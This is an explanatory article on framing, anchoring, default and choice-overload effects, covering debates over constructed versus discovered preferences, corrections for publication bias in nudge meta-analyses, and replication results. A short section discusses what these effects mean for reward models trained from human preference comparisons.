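# Framing, anchoring, default and choice-overload effects: which hold up, and what they mean for AI that learns people's preferences

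## What are these four effects, and why do they bear on whether people have stable preferences?

Framing, anchoring, default and choice-overload effects occur when the way a question is presented, rather than what is at stake, changes what people choose, estimate or pay. Psychologists and behavioural economists have studied such effects for about half a century. Their findings bear on a long dispute over whether people have settled preferences or work out what they want when asked. The dispute used to concern mainly economists and survey designers, but it now concerns engineers too, because many AI systems learn what people want from the choices they make.

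A framing effect is a change in choice that comes from describing the same options in different words. The standard example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman put to university students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group of students chooses between a programme that saves 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chooses between a programme under which 400 people die and another with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both groups face the same pair of programmes, because if 200 of the 600 live, 400 die.

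An anchoring effect is a shift in a numerical answer towards a number seen beforehand. People asked whether the Danube is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres, and then how long it is, tend to give higher estimates than people asked the same questions with 500 in place of 5,000. Psychologists call the number an incidental anchor when it is merely present, for example printed in the corner of the page, and nobody asks for a comparison.

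The default effect is the rise in the share of people who end up with an option when they get it unless they opt out. For example, more customers may buy travel insurance at an online checkout when the box for it is already ticked than when it is empty, even though they can untick it with a click. Choice overload is a fall in buying, choosing or satisfaction caused by offering more options, as when a grocer puts out twenty-four jams instead of six and sells fewer jars.

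### The invariance principle

Choosing differently in these cases violates invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) describes as the rule that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person would agree, on reflection, that they are. For example, telling a patient that 90 of 100 people live through an operation is the same as telling her that 10 die. Their 1981 paper compares this to eyesight, where moving the observer should not change which of two neighbouring mountains looks taller. The 1986 paper ranks the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already dropped the weaker ones, but invariance ranked near the top.

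Psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, divides the principle of invariance into two parts. Description invariance requires people to rank options the same way however the options are worded, and procedure invariance requires the same ranking whether people are asked to choose, rate or price them. A person who violates either one cannot be maximising a single utility function, because the function would have to change with the wording or the method of asking.

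Framing effects violate description invariance directly, if readers take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. The other three effects violate a related rule, that adding an irrelevant feature should not change how people rank the options. For defaults, the irrelevant feature is a pre-ticked box, which does not change the insurance policy. For anchoring, it is an arbitrary number, which does not change how a wine tastes. Choice overload requires a further step in the argument. A shopper who prefers apricot jam to buying nothing can still buy it when 23 other jams are on display, so the extra jams should not lead the shopper to buy nothing.

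Whether these effects are evidence against stable preferences depends on whether the change in context is really irrelevant. A customer may read the tick as the shop's advice, or may not think the policy is worth a click. Comparing twenty-four jams takes longer than comparing six. In these cases the context changes what people know or how much time or effort choosing takes, so a different choice need not break any rule. An effect can therefore be large and easy to reproduce but still be poor evidence against stable preferences.

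### Constructed or discovered?

On the constructed-preference view, people form a preference while answering a question, partly from features of the question, rather than retrieving one they already have. Slovic illustrates this with an old joke about three baseball umpires, in which one says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," while the other two say they call them as they see them or as they are.

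Much of the early evidence came from gambling. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people who price a bet seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards imprecisely, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the odds. If so, for some pairs of bets, the same person should choose one and put a higher price on the other. In a Las Vegas casino, they offered players an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips (otherwise losing 24) and a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips (otherwise losing 5). The players chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher selling price for the long shot. In a later experiment, Slovic, Tversky and Kahneman found that only a tenth of such reversals came from circular preferences. The rest were failures of procedure invariance, and most of them arose because people overpriced the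 long shot.

The result does not depend on money or gambling. Slovic also describes a choice between two road-safety programmes, in which 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives, so it is hard to say which percentage represents the public's preference.

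John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson described how people decide without consulting a list of preferences. Their "adaptive decision maker" has a stock of strategies (start from a number and adjust, go by the most important attribute, ignore whatever the options share) and chooses among them according to the time available, the complexity of the task and the kind of answer wanted. Slovic applies this to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, surgery and environmental policy. That leaves out many ordinary choices, such as whether a longtime coffee drinker takes milk.

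In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the reversals go away with experiments designed to address thirteen objections, including that psychologists had run the earlier studies and might have made people behave oddly. The reversals still occurred. Other researchers later eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and such results make the rival view appealing.

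Plott set out that view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences but do not know them at first. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes Plott as saying that people learn what they want by reflecting and practising. On this view, early answers to unfamiliar questions contain mistakes, which incentives and experience remove. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explore a similar reading, in which the anomalies are errors in what people state and leave standard theory intact.

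Kahneman objected that this leaves psychology only the mistakes to explain. He pointed out that people overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and that the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) add in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* that the hypothesis seems to protect expected utility theory from contrary evidence, since a defender can always reply that the subjects had too little practice or too little money at stake. They and Graham Loomes therefore had people do the tasks repeatedly for money. Sugden (2024) recalls in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that violations of the theory often persisted.

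Both views allow that practice may steady people's choices, but they disagree about where the choices settle. Tufano tested this by asking 200 people at an English university how much money they would want for drinking 60 millilitres of vinegar mixed with a soft drink. They traded in small markets over six rounds and saw the market price after each. People were assigned to markets at random, so average distaste should have been about the same in each market, and if people were discovering their own distaste, the market averages should have stayed close together. Instead, the market a person was in accounted for 17% of the variation in asking prices in the first round and 57% by the sixth. People had moved towards the price in their own market, so prices became steadier within each market but differed more between markets. Tufano notes that another experiment found no significant effect of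 this kind, and hardly anyone has views on vinegar drinks to begin with. Still, the result is evidence against treating stable choices as proof of a discovered preference.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, give a different reason for the same caution. Their 646 online players spent a budget on imaginary fruits whose values the experimenters had fixed, and learned a fruit's value only by buying it. Choices grew steadier over the rounds, but the players never tried some fruits they would have liked. Someone who stops trying new things stops learning about her tastes, so her choices look settled whether or not she knows them. Since the experimenters supplied the tastes, the study cannot show that people have any to discover. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, gave people the same choice about risk before and after 24 practice rounds with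 dice. They found no systematic shift in three of their four tasks and a marginal one in the fourth, but the practice was unpaid and Plott's hypothesis requires incentives. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed, which seems fair, though they list several experiments in which choices became more consistent as people gained experience.

Kahneman's later view was somewhere in between. In 2015 emails that Sugden has published, he said people can often tell which of two conflicting answers reflects what they really want. For example, a person who saves nothing may feel that her real wish is to save. But when he and Tversky confronted people with their own conflicting answers to the disease problem, they were dumbfounded, and neither wording seemed truer to them. "Preference is gone," he wrote. Sugden doubts that people have a reliable sense of a true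 self even in easier cases such as saving. Kahneman's observation was informal, but it suggests that the same person can have a stable preference about pensions and no stable preference about how to respond to an epidemic.

### Beliefs, values and plain inconsistency

The Danube question has a correct answer, so if the number 5,000 raises a person's estimate, it has changed a belief, and we learn nothing about what she wants. If the number instead raises the amount she would pay for a Danube cruise, there is no correct answer to check against, and the cause could be a change in either her values or her beliefs. For example, the high number may have led her to think that cruises usually cost a lot and must be good. Delaney and colleagues draw a similar distinction between learning about the objective circumstances of a choice and learning about one's own tastes. A person's values have shifted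 only if she understands the options equally well in both conditions but weighs them differently. Much of the evidence on anchoring concerns estimates of fact, so it bears only indirectly on constructed preferences.

People can also be plainly inconsistent, giving different answers to an identically worded question on different days. Nothing in the question explains the change, and it need not lean in any direction. In an experiment that compares groups, such noise makes a context effect harder to detect but does not produce one, except by chance. Even if the average effect is zero, individuals may not be answering consistently, because equal numbers may have switched in opposite directions.

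### What a preference learner does with a choice

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons. The most familiar kind is used to train chatbots, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on this procedure. People pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores how much people would like an output, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues say the procedure assumes that the person has a preference between the two answers and that the task captures it. They think this is plausible where one answer is clearly better,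 and much less so for judgements about harm or political neutrality.

The usual reward model treats each pick as a noisy sign of a hidden difference in quality. With enough data, random errors cancel out, but a context effect remains because it pushes everyone the same way. Wu (2026) puts this contrast at the centre of the problem in *Aligning to Illusions*. If the wording of the instructions adds ten percentage points to the share of people who pick the cautious answer, a million more comparisons under the same wording only make the wrong figure more precise. A small effect can tip close calls and little else, while a large one can make the reward model reflect the questionnaire as much as people's preferences. If the effect is absent, correcting for it introduces an error. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the further difficulty that conversations with an AI system may help to form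 the preferences the system then measures.

### Two measures of size

Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean. Suppose people who saw a high number put the Danube at 3,400 kilometres on average, people who saw a low number put it at 3,000, and the standard deviation in each group is 800. Then d = (3,400 − 3,000) / 800 = 0.5. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 69% of the high-number group lie above the other group's average. If the standard deviation were 2,000, the same 400-kilometre gap would give a d of 0.2. Many papers report Hedges' g, which is nearly the same but corrects for small samples.

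For yes-or-no choices, researchers often use the odds ratio, which is the odds of a choice in one condition divided by the odds in the other. Suppose 60 of 100 customers take the insurance when the box is already ticked, and 40 of 100 when it is empty. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 40/60 ≈ 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25; a value of 1 would mean no effect. Only 1.5 times as many people bought the policy, so the odds ratio is not the ratio of buyers. The change in the share of buyers also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of customers took the insurance when the box was empty, the same odds ratio would raise the share to about 2.2%.

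You can't tell from either number whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot. Averages of either one across published studies also tend to be too high, because significant or welcome results are more likely to be published.

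## How can we tell whether a published effect is real, and how large it is?

Researchers can check a published effect by running the experiment again or by averaging the experiments that others have already run. A direct replication repeats the original with the same materials and procedure on new people. The most convincing ones run at dozens of sites at once, and the organisers fix the analysis beforehand and report every site's results. A meta-analysis is an average of existing studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones. It needs fewer resources than a replication and can cover hundreds of versions of an effect, while a replication project usually tests one.

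A meta-analyst can average only the results she can find, and results showing little or no effect are harder to find. A multi-site replication avoids this problem, but it provides evidence mostly about one task. If thirty laboratories give students the disease problem and get similar results, we know a lot about that problem but less about how the wording of pension letters affects people's choices.

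### How publication inflates an average

Suppose an effect is real but small, with a true d of 0.2, and many teams each test it on two groups of 50 people. Chance alone scatters their estimates around 0.2, with a standard deviation (called the standard error) of about 0.2. By the usual convention a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means a d of about 0.39. So a team can get a significant positive result only by overestimating the effect nearly twofold, and about 17% of teams will do so. If journals print those results and no others, the published average is

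0.2 + 0.2 × (0.252 / 0.169) ≈ 0.5

where 0.252 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off and 0.169 is the area beyond it. Readers of the journals see an effect two and a half times its true size.

If the true effect were zero, one team in forty would still get a significant positive result, and those results would average about 0.47. So we should expect a published average of about 0.5 from studies of this size whether the effect is small or absent. Larger samples help a lot. With 500 people per group, the cut-off for significance falls to 0.12. If the true effect is 0.2, 89% of teams pass that cut-off and the published average is 0.21.

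This distortion is called publication bias. Journal editors contribute to it, but researchers inflate the average in much the same way when they don't publish a disappointing study, or when they try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

### Ways of correcting for it

One approach is to model the filter. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, set out the mathematics of these selection models. The analyst assumes that the true effects in different studies follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The second number measures heterogeneity, the real variation between studies that would remain even if every study were enormous. Sampling error widens the curve further. She then multiplies it by a weight w, which is the relative chance that a result of a given strength gets published:

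density of published estimates ∝ Normal(μ, τ² + SE²) × w(estimate / SE)

For example, w might be 1 for significant positive results and some unknown fraction for all others. A computer searches for the values of μ, τ and the fraction that best fit the published results. If the fraction comes out at 0.1, a non-significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a significant positive one.

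The method can work even when every non-significant study is missing, because the distribution of the significant estimates depends on the size of the true effect. In the example with 50 people per group, about 60% of the published estimates would lie between the significance cut-off of 0.39 and 0.5. If the true effect were 0.5, only about 29% would.

A second approach uses the fact that small studies need large estimates to reach significance. In the precision-effect test (PET), the analyst plots each study's estimate against its standard error and fits a line. The line's value at a standard error of zero is the predicted result of an infinitely large study. A variant, PEESE, uses the squared standard error instead. Egger's test, a common check for publication bias, tests whether small studies report systematically larger effects.

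Suppose the true effect is 0.2, only significant positive results are published, and half the published studies have 50 people per group while the other half have 500. The average published effect is then 0.50 in the small studies and 0.21 in the large ones. PET corrects the effect to 0.08, which is too low, and PEESE corrects it to 0.18, which is nearly right. If the true effect is instead zero, PET gives exactly zero and PEESE gives 0.11. Analysts therefore often start with PET and switch to PEESE only if PET shows a significant effect.

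Both versions go wrong when small studies have larger effects for reasons other than suppressed results. A researcher who talks to people face to face can reach fewer of them than one who sends letters, but may persuade a larger share. The regression treats that difference as bias and removes it. Correlations can also mislead the regression. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* points out that the standard error of a correlation depends on the correlation's size, so the two are related even when nobody has suppressed any results.

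Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) averages across these corrections instead of choosing one. The analyst fits 36 models, which cover every combination of assumptions about whether the average effect is zero, whether the true effects vary, and whether publication bias is absent or takes one of eight forms (six selection models, PET and PEESE). Models that predicted the data better get more weight. Models that assume an average effect of zero pull the estimate towards zero, which is why many RoBMA intervals end at exactly 0.00. The analyst also reports a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit the models with an effect than the models without one, or the reverse. A value of 1 favours neither, and a value above 10 is strong evidence.

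Z-curve analyzes the strength of the evidence, using each estimate's z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error). Without selection, a histogram of these scores should be fairly smooth, so an abrupt jump at 1.96 or at zero suggests that results are missing. The analyst then fits a mixture of bell curves to the significant scores to estimate two rates. The expected discovery rate is the share of all studies, published or not, that would have been significant. The expected replication rate is the share of significant results that would be significant again in an exact repeat. In the example with 50 people per group, all the published results are significant, but both rates are about 17%. Sorić's formula converts the discovery rate into an upper limit on the share of significant results that are false positives. Here the limit is (1/0.17 − 1) × (0.05/0.95), or about 26%, although none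 of the results in this example is a false positive.

Corrections for publication bias can be tested on data with nothing missing. Bartoš and Schimmack applied theirs to 55 estimates of the framing effect from Many Labs 2, a multi-site replication project that reported every result. The average was 0.44 before correction and 0.42 after it. Among the project's other 27 effects, the method wrongly detected bias in three. By contrast, when they corrected the average from 37 trials that tried to change people's behaviour by comparing them with others, it fell from 0.17 to −0.01. The original meta-analysts had run Egger's test on those trials and judged bias unlikely.

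Corrections for publication bias can also remove too little of it. Psychologists have long reported that people who have to recall many examples of something judge it to be rarer because recalling them is hard. Bartoš and Schimmack corrected 298 estimates of this effect for what they describe as extreme bias and still found overwhelming evidence for it, but a large replication had found no significant effect. When a good replication and a corrected average disagree about the same task, the replication deserves more weight because it does not depend on a guess about which results are missing from the literature.

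### The dispute over the average nudge

The choice of correction has mattered most for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) gathered more than 200 studies with over two million participants and sorted the nudges into three groups. Information nudges tell people something, such as how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend. Structure nudges rearrange the options, including by setting defaults and changing the range of options or their consequences.

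Mertens and colleagues first reported an average nudge effect of 0.45, which became 0.43, over 447 effects, after a correction to the data. Structure nudges had the largest effects. The average was precise, but individual nudges varied so much that they expected 95% of true effects to lie between −0.48 and 1.39, and about 15% of nudges to backfire. They also found larger effects in smaller studies. They calculated that moderate publication bias would reduce the average to 0.31, and severe bias to 0.08 in the corrected data. They thought the data only partly supported the severe scenario, and kept the average without adjusting for publication bias as their main result.

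The journal published three critical letters in July 2022. In one, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) applied RoBMA to the same data. The method could not properly handle several results from one study, so they ran it twice, first treating all the results as independent and then keeping only the most precise result from each study.

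| Nudges | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 [0.00, 0.14] | 0.11 [0.00, 0.24] |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.00] | 0.00 [0.00, 0.07] |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 [0.00, 0.07] | 0.01 [0.00, 0.12] |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 [0.00, 0.43] | 0.23 [0.00, 0.49] |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, the range in which the average lies with 95% probability if the models are right. The Bayes factor against an average effect was 34 to 1 for information nudges and 9 to 1 for assistance nudges. It was close to 1 for structure nudges and for all nudges together, so the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. The interval for structure nudges runs from zero to 0.43, the size of the original overall average. In the analysis of the most precise results, the evidence favoured an effect by about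 3 to 1, both overall and for structure nudges. The letter therefore gives good reason to doubt that providing information does much on average, but hardly any reason to doubt that defaults work.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. A selection model gave −0.01. Averaging only the studies large enough to reliably detect the effect gave 0.07, and "trim and fill", which adds mirror images of the studies that seem to be missing, gave 0.08. They emphasised the variation in effects more than the average, and named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. In the third letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) showed that in most areas of behaviour the published effects cut off abruptly near zero but have a long tail of large values.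 About 63% of the effects were below the overall average, so the average overstated what a typical study had found.

### Does an average nudge mean anything?

The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected on their blog, Data Colada, to both the original average and the corrected ones. In *Meaningless Means #1*, they looked up the largest and smallest effects in two of the categories. The largest effect on food choice, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta on some days, and people ate more on those days. The scientist who ran the study told them it had nothing to do with nudging. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online experiment in which moving the vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu made people less likely to choose them. The experimenters had expected this, so the effect could equally be counted as +0.24. The average of the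 two effects, 1.42, is no help in predicting what will happen if a canteen moves its salads.

One of the plainer errors involved a trial of bedtime text messages with 46 teenagers. The messages had no significant effect on sleep overall, but they had a significant effect among the 20 white participants. The meta-analysis included only the result for those 20 (d = 1.18), which introduced a selection bias that the original study did not have.

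Simmons and colleagues also doubted the corrections. Maier's team had estimated the average effect on financial decisions at exactly zero, with no sign of variation between studies. That would mean that neither giving drivers one kind of car insurance by default nor reminding borrowers that they signed an honour code has any effect. Simmons and colleagues suggested that bias might sometimes make nudges look less effective than they are, since researchers may not bother to test or publish a nudge that obviously works.

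Maier's team replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that they had adopted the original collection of studies in order to criticise it, and would now call their letter "No Overall Evidence". But they defended averaging. A restaurant with five stars from two reviews is probably not better than one with 4.7 stars from two hundred, so a sensible diner marks the first one down towards the typical rating. By the same logic, they reduced the estimated effect of the bedtime messages on white teenagers from 1.18 to 0.07. Even after correction, the nudges' effects varied, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and about a fifth were above 0.3.

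The analogy is good as long as the effects being compared are similar. It is surely right to lower the estimate from a study of 20 teenagers, but it is much harder to justify lowering the estimate for a default because reminders don't work, since the two have little in common beyond the word "nudge".

Ulrich Schimmack, who helped develop z-curve, raised a different objection in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 post on his blog Replication Index. He explains that the corrected averages depend on assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, and many of them are close to zero. A symmetric curve that fits this pattern is centred near zero, so the model implies that there are roughly as many harmful nudges as helpful ones and that the missing harmful ones went unpublished. But the same pattern would appear if most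 nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. We can't tell which explanation is right from published results alone.

His objection has merit. Maier's team reported a mean effect of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If effects follow a bell curve with those values, about 45% of nudges push people the wrong way, and about one in seven does so by more than 0.3. Some nudges do backfire, but it would be surprising if designers did little better than chance at choosing nudges that work in the intended direction.

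Schimmack then fitted z-curve to the positive results only, which requires no assumption about the negative ones. He estimated a mean effect of 0.37 for all positive results (95% interval 0.14 to 0.60) and 0.60 for those that were also significant. He expected 72% of the significant results to be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. The expected discovery rate was 46%, while 66% of the positive results were actually significant. The interval around the 46% estimate ran from 17% to 73%, so he could not rule out substantial selection.

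We can't use these estimates to answer the question Maier's team asked. A city official choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether its result will be positive, and half of all studies of a useless nudge would produce a positive estimate by chance. So 0.37 is too high a forecast for an untested nudge. Schimmack himself warns against replacing one headline number with another. But his estimates are evidence against the stronger reading of the 2022 letters, that the successes were mostly luck.

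### Trials with nothing missing

Complete records are a better way to settle the matter than another model of what is missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained records of every trial that two "nudge units" had run from 2015 to July 2019. These teams apply behavioural science to government services in the United States. One works with federal agencies, and the other is the North American office of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team. The main comparison is between 126 of the units' randomised trials, which covered over 23 million people, and 26 published trials of 74 nudges.

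In the published trials, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from a base of 26%. In the nudge units' trials, the average rise was 1.4 points, from a base of about 17%. By the usual conversion from odds ratios, a 1.4-point rise is a d of roughly 0.05. This is close to the average that Maier's team found, though their trials differ a good deal from the nudge units'.

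The most obvious difference was sample size. The median published nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, enough to reliably detect a rise of 6.3 points, while the median nudge-unit trial had about 10,000 and could detect 0.8 points. In published papers, the best result was also over four times as likely to fall just above the significance threshold as just below it. The nudge units' records showed no such pattern. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without any significant result had only about a 10% chance of being published. Correcting for this lowered the published average to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. They thought publication bias, made worse by small samples, could explain the entire gap.

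Differences between the nudges may also explain part of the gap between the academic and government results. The academics used more face-to-face contact, while the government teams relied on letters and emails and faced more constraints on what they could try. Such differences accounted for about two thirds of the gap when DellaVigna and Linos left sample size out of the calculation. But sample size and type of nudge are correlated, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations. DellaVigna and Linos also found that a single bell curve was too restrictive for the published effects and had to use a mixture of several to avoid a biased estimate, which supports Schimmack.

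The published figure also contained errors. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, traced the three largest effects to a Swedish supermarket, where telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than ordinary ones apparently raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. The experimenters had compared sales with the previous week's instead of assigning shoppers at random. The fourth-largest effect came from a researcher whose university had found him guilty of misconduct. When DellaVigna and Linos rechecked the largest half of the effects and dropped the faulty studies, the published average fell to 6.4 percentage points, still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

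The 1.4-point effect is a fair estimate for reminders, simpler letters and similar nudges, but not for defaults. Only one nudge-unit trial changed a default, and DellaVigna and Linos left it out of the main comparison. They note that government teams can rarely change defaults and that such changes tend to have larger effects.

### Meta-analyses of meta-analyses

*Assessing nudge impact* (2025), by Hu, Xia and colleagues, combined fourteen meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. According to the summary in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the average effect was 0.27. Averaging over several models of publication bias gave 0.29, but correcting for the larger effects in small studies reduced it to 0.004. Even with this much data, the answer depends on the correction as much as it did in 2022. Hu's team cautioned that such corrections can go too far and that their synthesis inherits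 the faults of the meta-analyses in it, only three of which had a registered plan. Structure nudges again had a larger average effect than information nudges (0.40 compared with 0.23), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, covered a broader range of interventions, including financial incentives and training. Across 269 meta-analyses, the average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it, with an interval from 0.044 to 0.08, so a small effect remained. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found an average effect of 0.093 in the desired direction, which fell to 0.000 after correction. However, the result was inconclusive when they used selection models alone.

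The published average effect of 0.43 is much too high as a forecast for nudges in general, and a value between zero and 0.1 is more realistic for cheap informational ones. The average is also a poor guide to any particular nudge. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, stress that even a single nudge can work very well in some conditions and not at all in others.

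### How often do published findings replicate?

Most published effects have neither a multi-site replication nor a complete set of records. For these, it helps to know how often findings in the same fields replicate. The best recent evidence is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature*. The replicators randomly selected papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology and economics to education, but could repeat only the studies for which they found willing and able researchers. They completed replications of 274 positive findings from 164 papers. Other researchers reviewed the plans beforehand, and the typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

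About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was significant and in the same direction as the original. Counting findings instead of papers, the replication rate was 55%. For roughly one paper in ten, the new result was significant in the opposite direction. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across the six disciplines, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

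The replicators also applied twelve other definitions of success, and the success rates under all thirteen ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the strictest, a replication succeeds if the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval. Under the most generous, it succeeds if the old and new data pooled together show a significant effect, so the original result helps determine whether it replicated.

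A failed replication does not prove the first result false. The replicators had selected only positive findings, so they expected some decline even if the original studies had been reported honestly, and no replication is exact. For instance, someone repeating a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama as the sitting president has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. Still, the median correlation fell sharply, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, those correspond to a d of about 0.52 and 0.20, almost exactly the gap in the worked example, where journals print only significant results from groups of 50. Without other information, a reader should give a significant finding from these fields about even odds of replicating and expect the effect to be less than half as large as reported.

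## Does the wording of a question change what people choose?

When Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem stated how many people each programme would save, 72% of students chose to save 200 for certain and 28% took the gamble. When it stated how many would die, only 22% accepted 400 certain deaths and 78% took the gamble. The change in wording raised the gamble's share by 50 percentage points, although every programme leaves 200 people alive on average.

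They explained this with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of lives. A reader who learns that 200 people "will be saved" takes 600 deaths as the reference point. Saving 200 for certain is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 only ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. A reader who learns that 400 "will die" takes no deaths as the reference point. The certain loss weighs √400 = 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 weighs ⅔ × √600 ≈ 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. The full theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities, but the diminishing effect of each additional life is enough to reverse the choice.

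### The disease problem at 36 sites

The best test of the original result is the first Many Labs project, which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) describe in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They tested 13 psychological effects in one short browser session, so every site used the same procedure. The 6,344 participants came from 36 samples, of which 27 took part in laboratories and nine online. Twenty-five of the samples were American. Nearly all the tasks appeared in random order, and the team specified its main analyses before collecting any data. In the disease problem, each site's version named the site's own country, and the team dropped "Asian" from the original's "unusual Asian disease".

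The framing effect had a d of 0.60 (99% interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. If choices overall split about evenly, that is a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two wordings, instead of 50. The effect was significant at 31 of the 36 sites and never significantly reversed. It varied no more between sites than expected by chance, and was about the same in America as elsewhere and in laboratories as online. The effects of nudges vary much more widely, but this consistency was found for only one problem.

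The same project also tested a much older wording effect. In 1941 Rugg reported that 62% of Americans would not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% would forbid them. Klein and colleagues give the original effect as 0.65 and their own as 1.96. Both numbers call for caution. The first is the logarithm of the odds ratio, and the usual conversion of Rugg's percentages to d gives about 0.36. The second implies a gap of at least 65 percentage points, which would mean that about two thirds of people would neither allow nor forbid the speeches.

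That is hard to believe when Rugg's gap was 16 points. If the analysis compared "yes" answers to the two questions without reversing one of them, even perfectly consistent people could produce a gap this large, because anyone who would allow the speeches says yes to the first question and no to the second. The effect also varied a lot between sites and differed between American and foreign samples, which would happen if it partly reflected support for free speech. So the 1.96 is poor evidence that wording matters more now than in 1941. Refusing to allow something also differs slightly from forbidding it, since a person can think a speech wrong without wanting a law against it.

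### A five-dollar saving and some money gambles

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested another problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. A shopper is about to buy one item for $15 and another for $125 when she learns that a branch 20 minutes away sells one of them for $5 less. In the original study, 68% said they would make the trip if the discount was on the cheap item and 29% if it was on the expensive one, although the trip and the saving were the same. *Many Labs 2* updated the prices, changed the goods to a vase and a wall hanging, and put the problem to 7,228 people. The shares were 49% and 32%, so the odds ratio fell from 4.96 to 2.06 and d from 1.08 to 0.40. Again the effect hardly varied between sites.

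This problem fits the definition of framing only loosely, because its two versions differ in a fact (which item is cheaper elsewhere) as well as in wording. That fact shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the total bill. But some people may be willing to travel 20 minutes to avoid a shop that charges $15 for something that costs $10 elsewhere, and they would be responding to more than the wording.

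Prospect theory's own evidence has also held up in a large replication. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 problems about money from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In one problem of the pair that tests framing, people imagine they have received 1,000 and choose between a certain 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, they imagine they have received 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer the same final sums, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People who ignore the initial sum see a gain in the first problem and a loss in the second.

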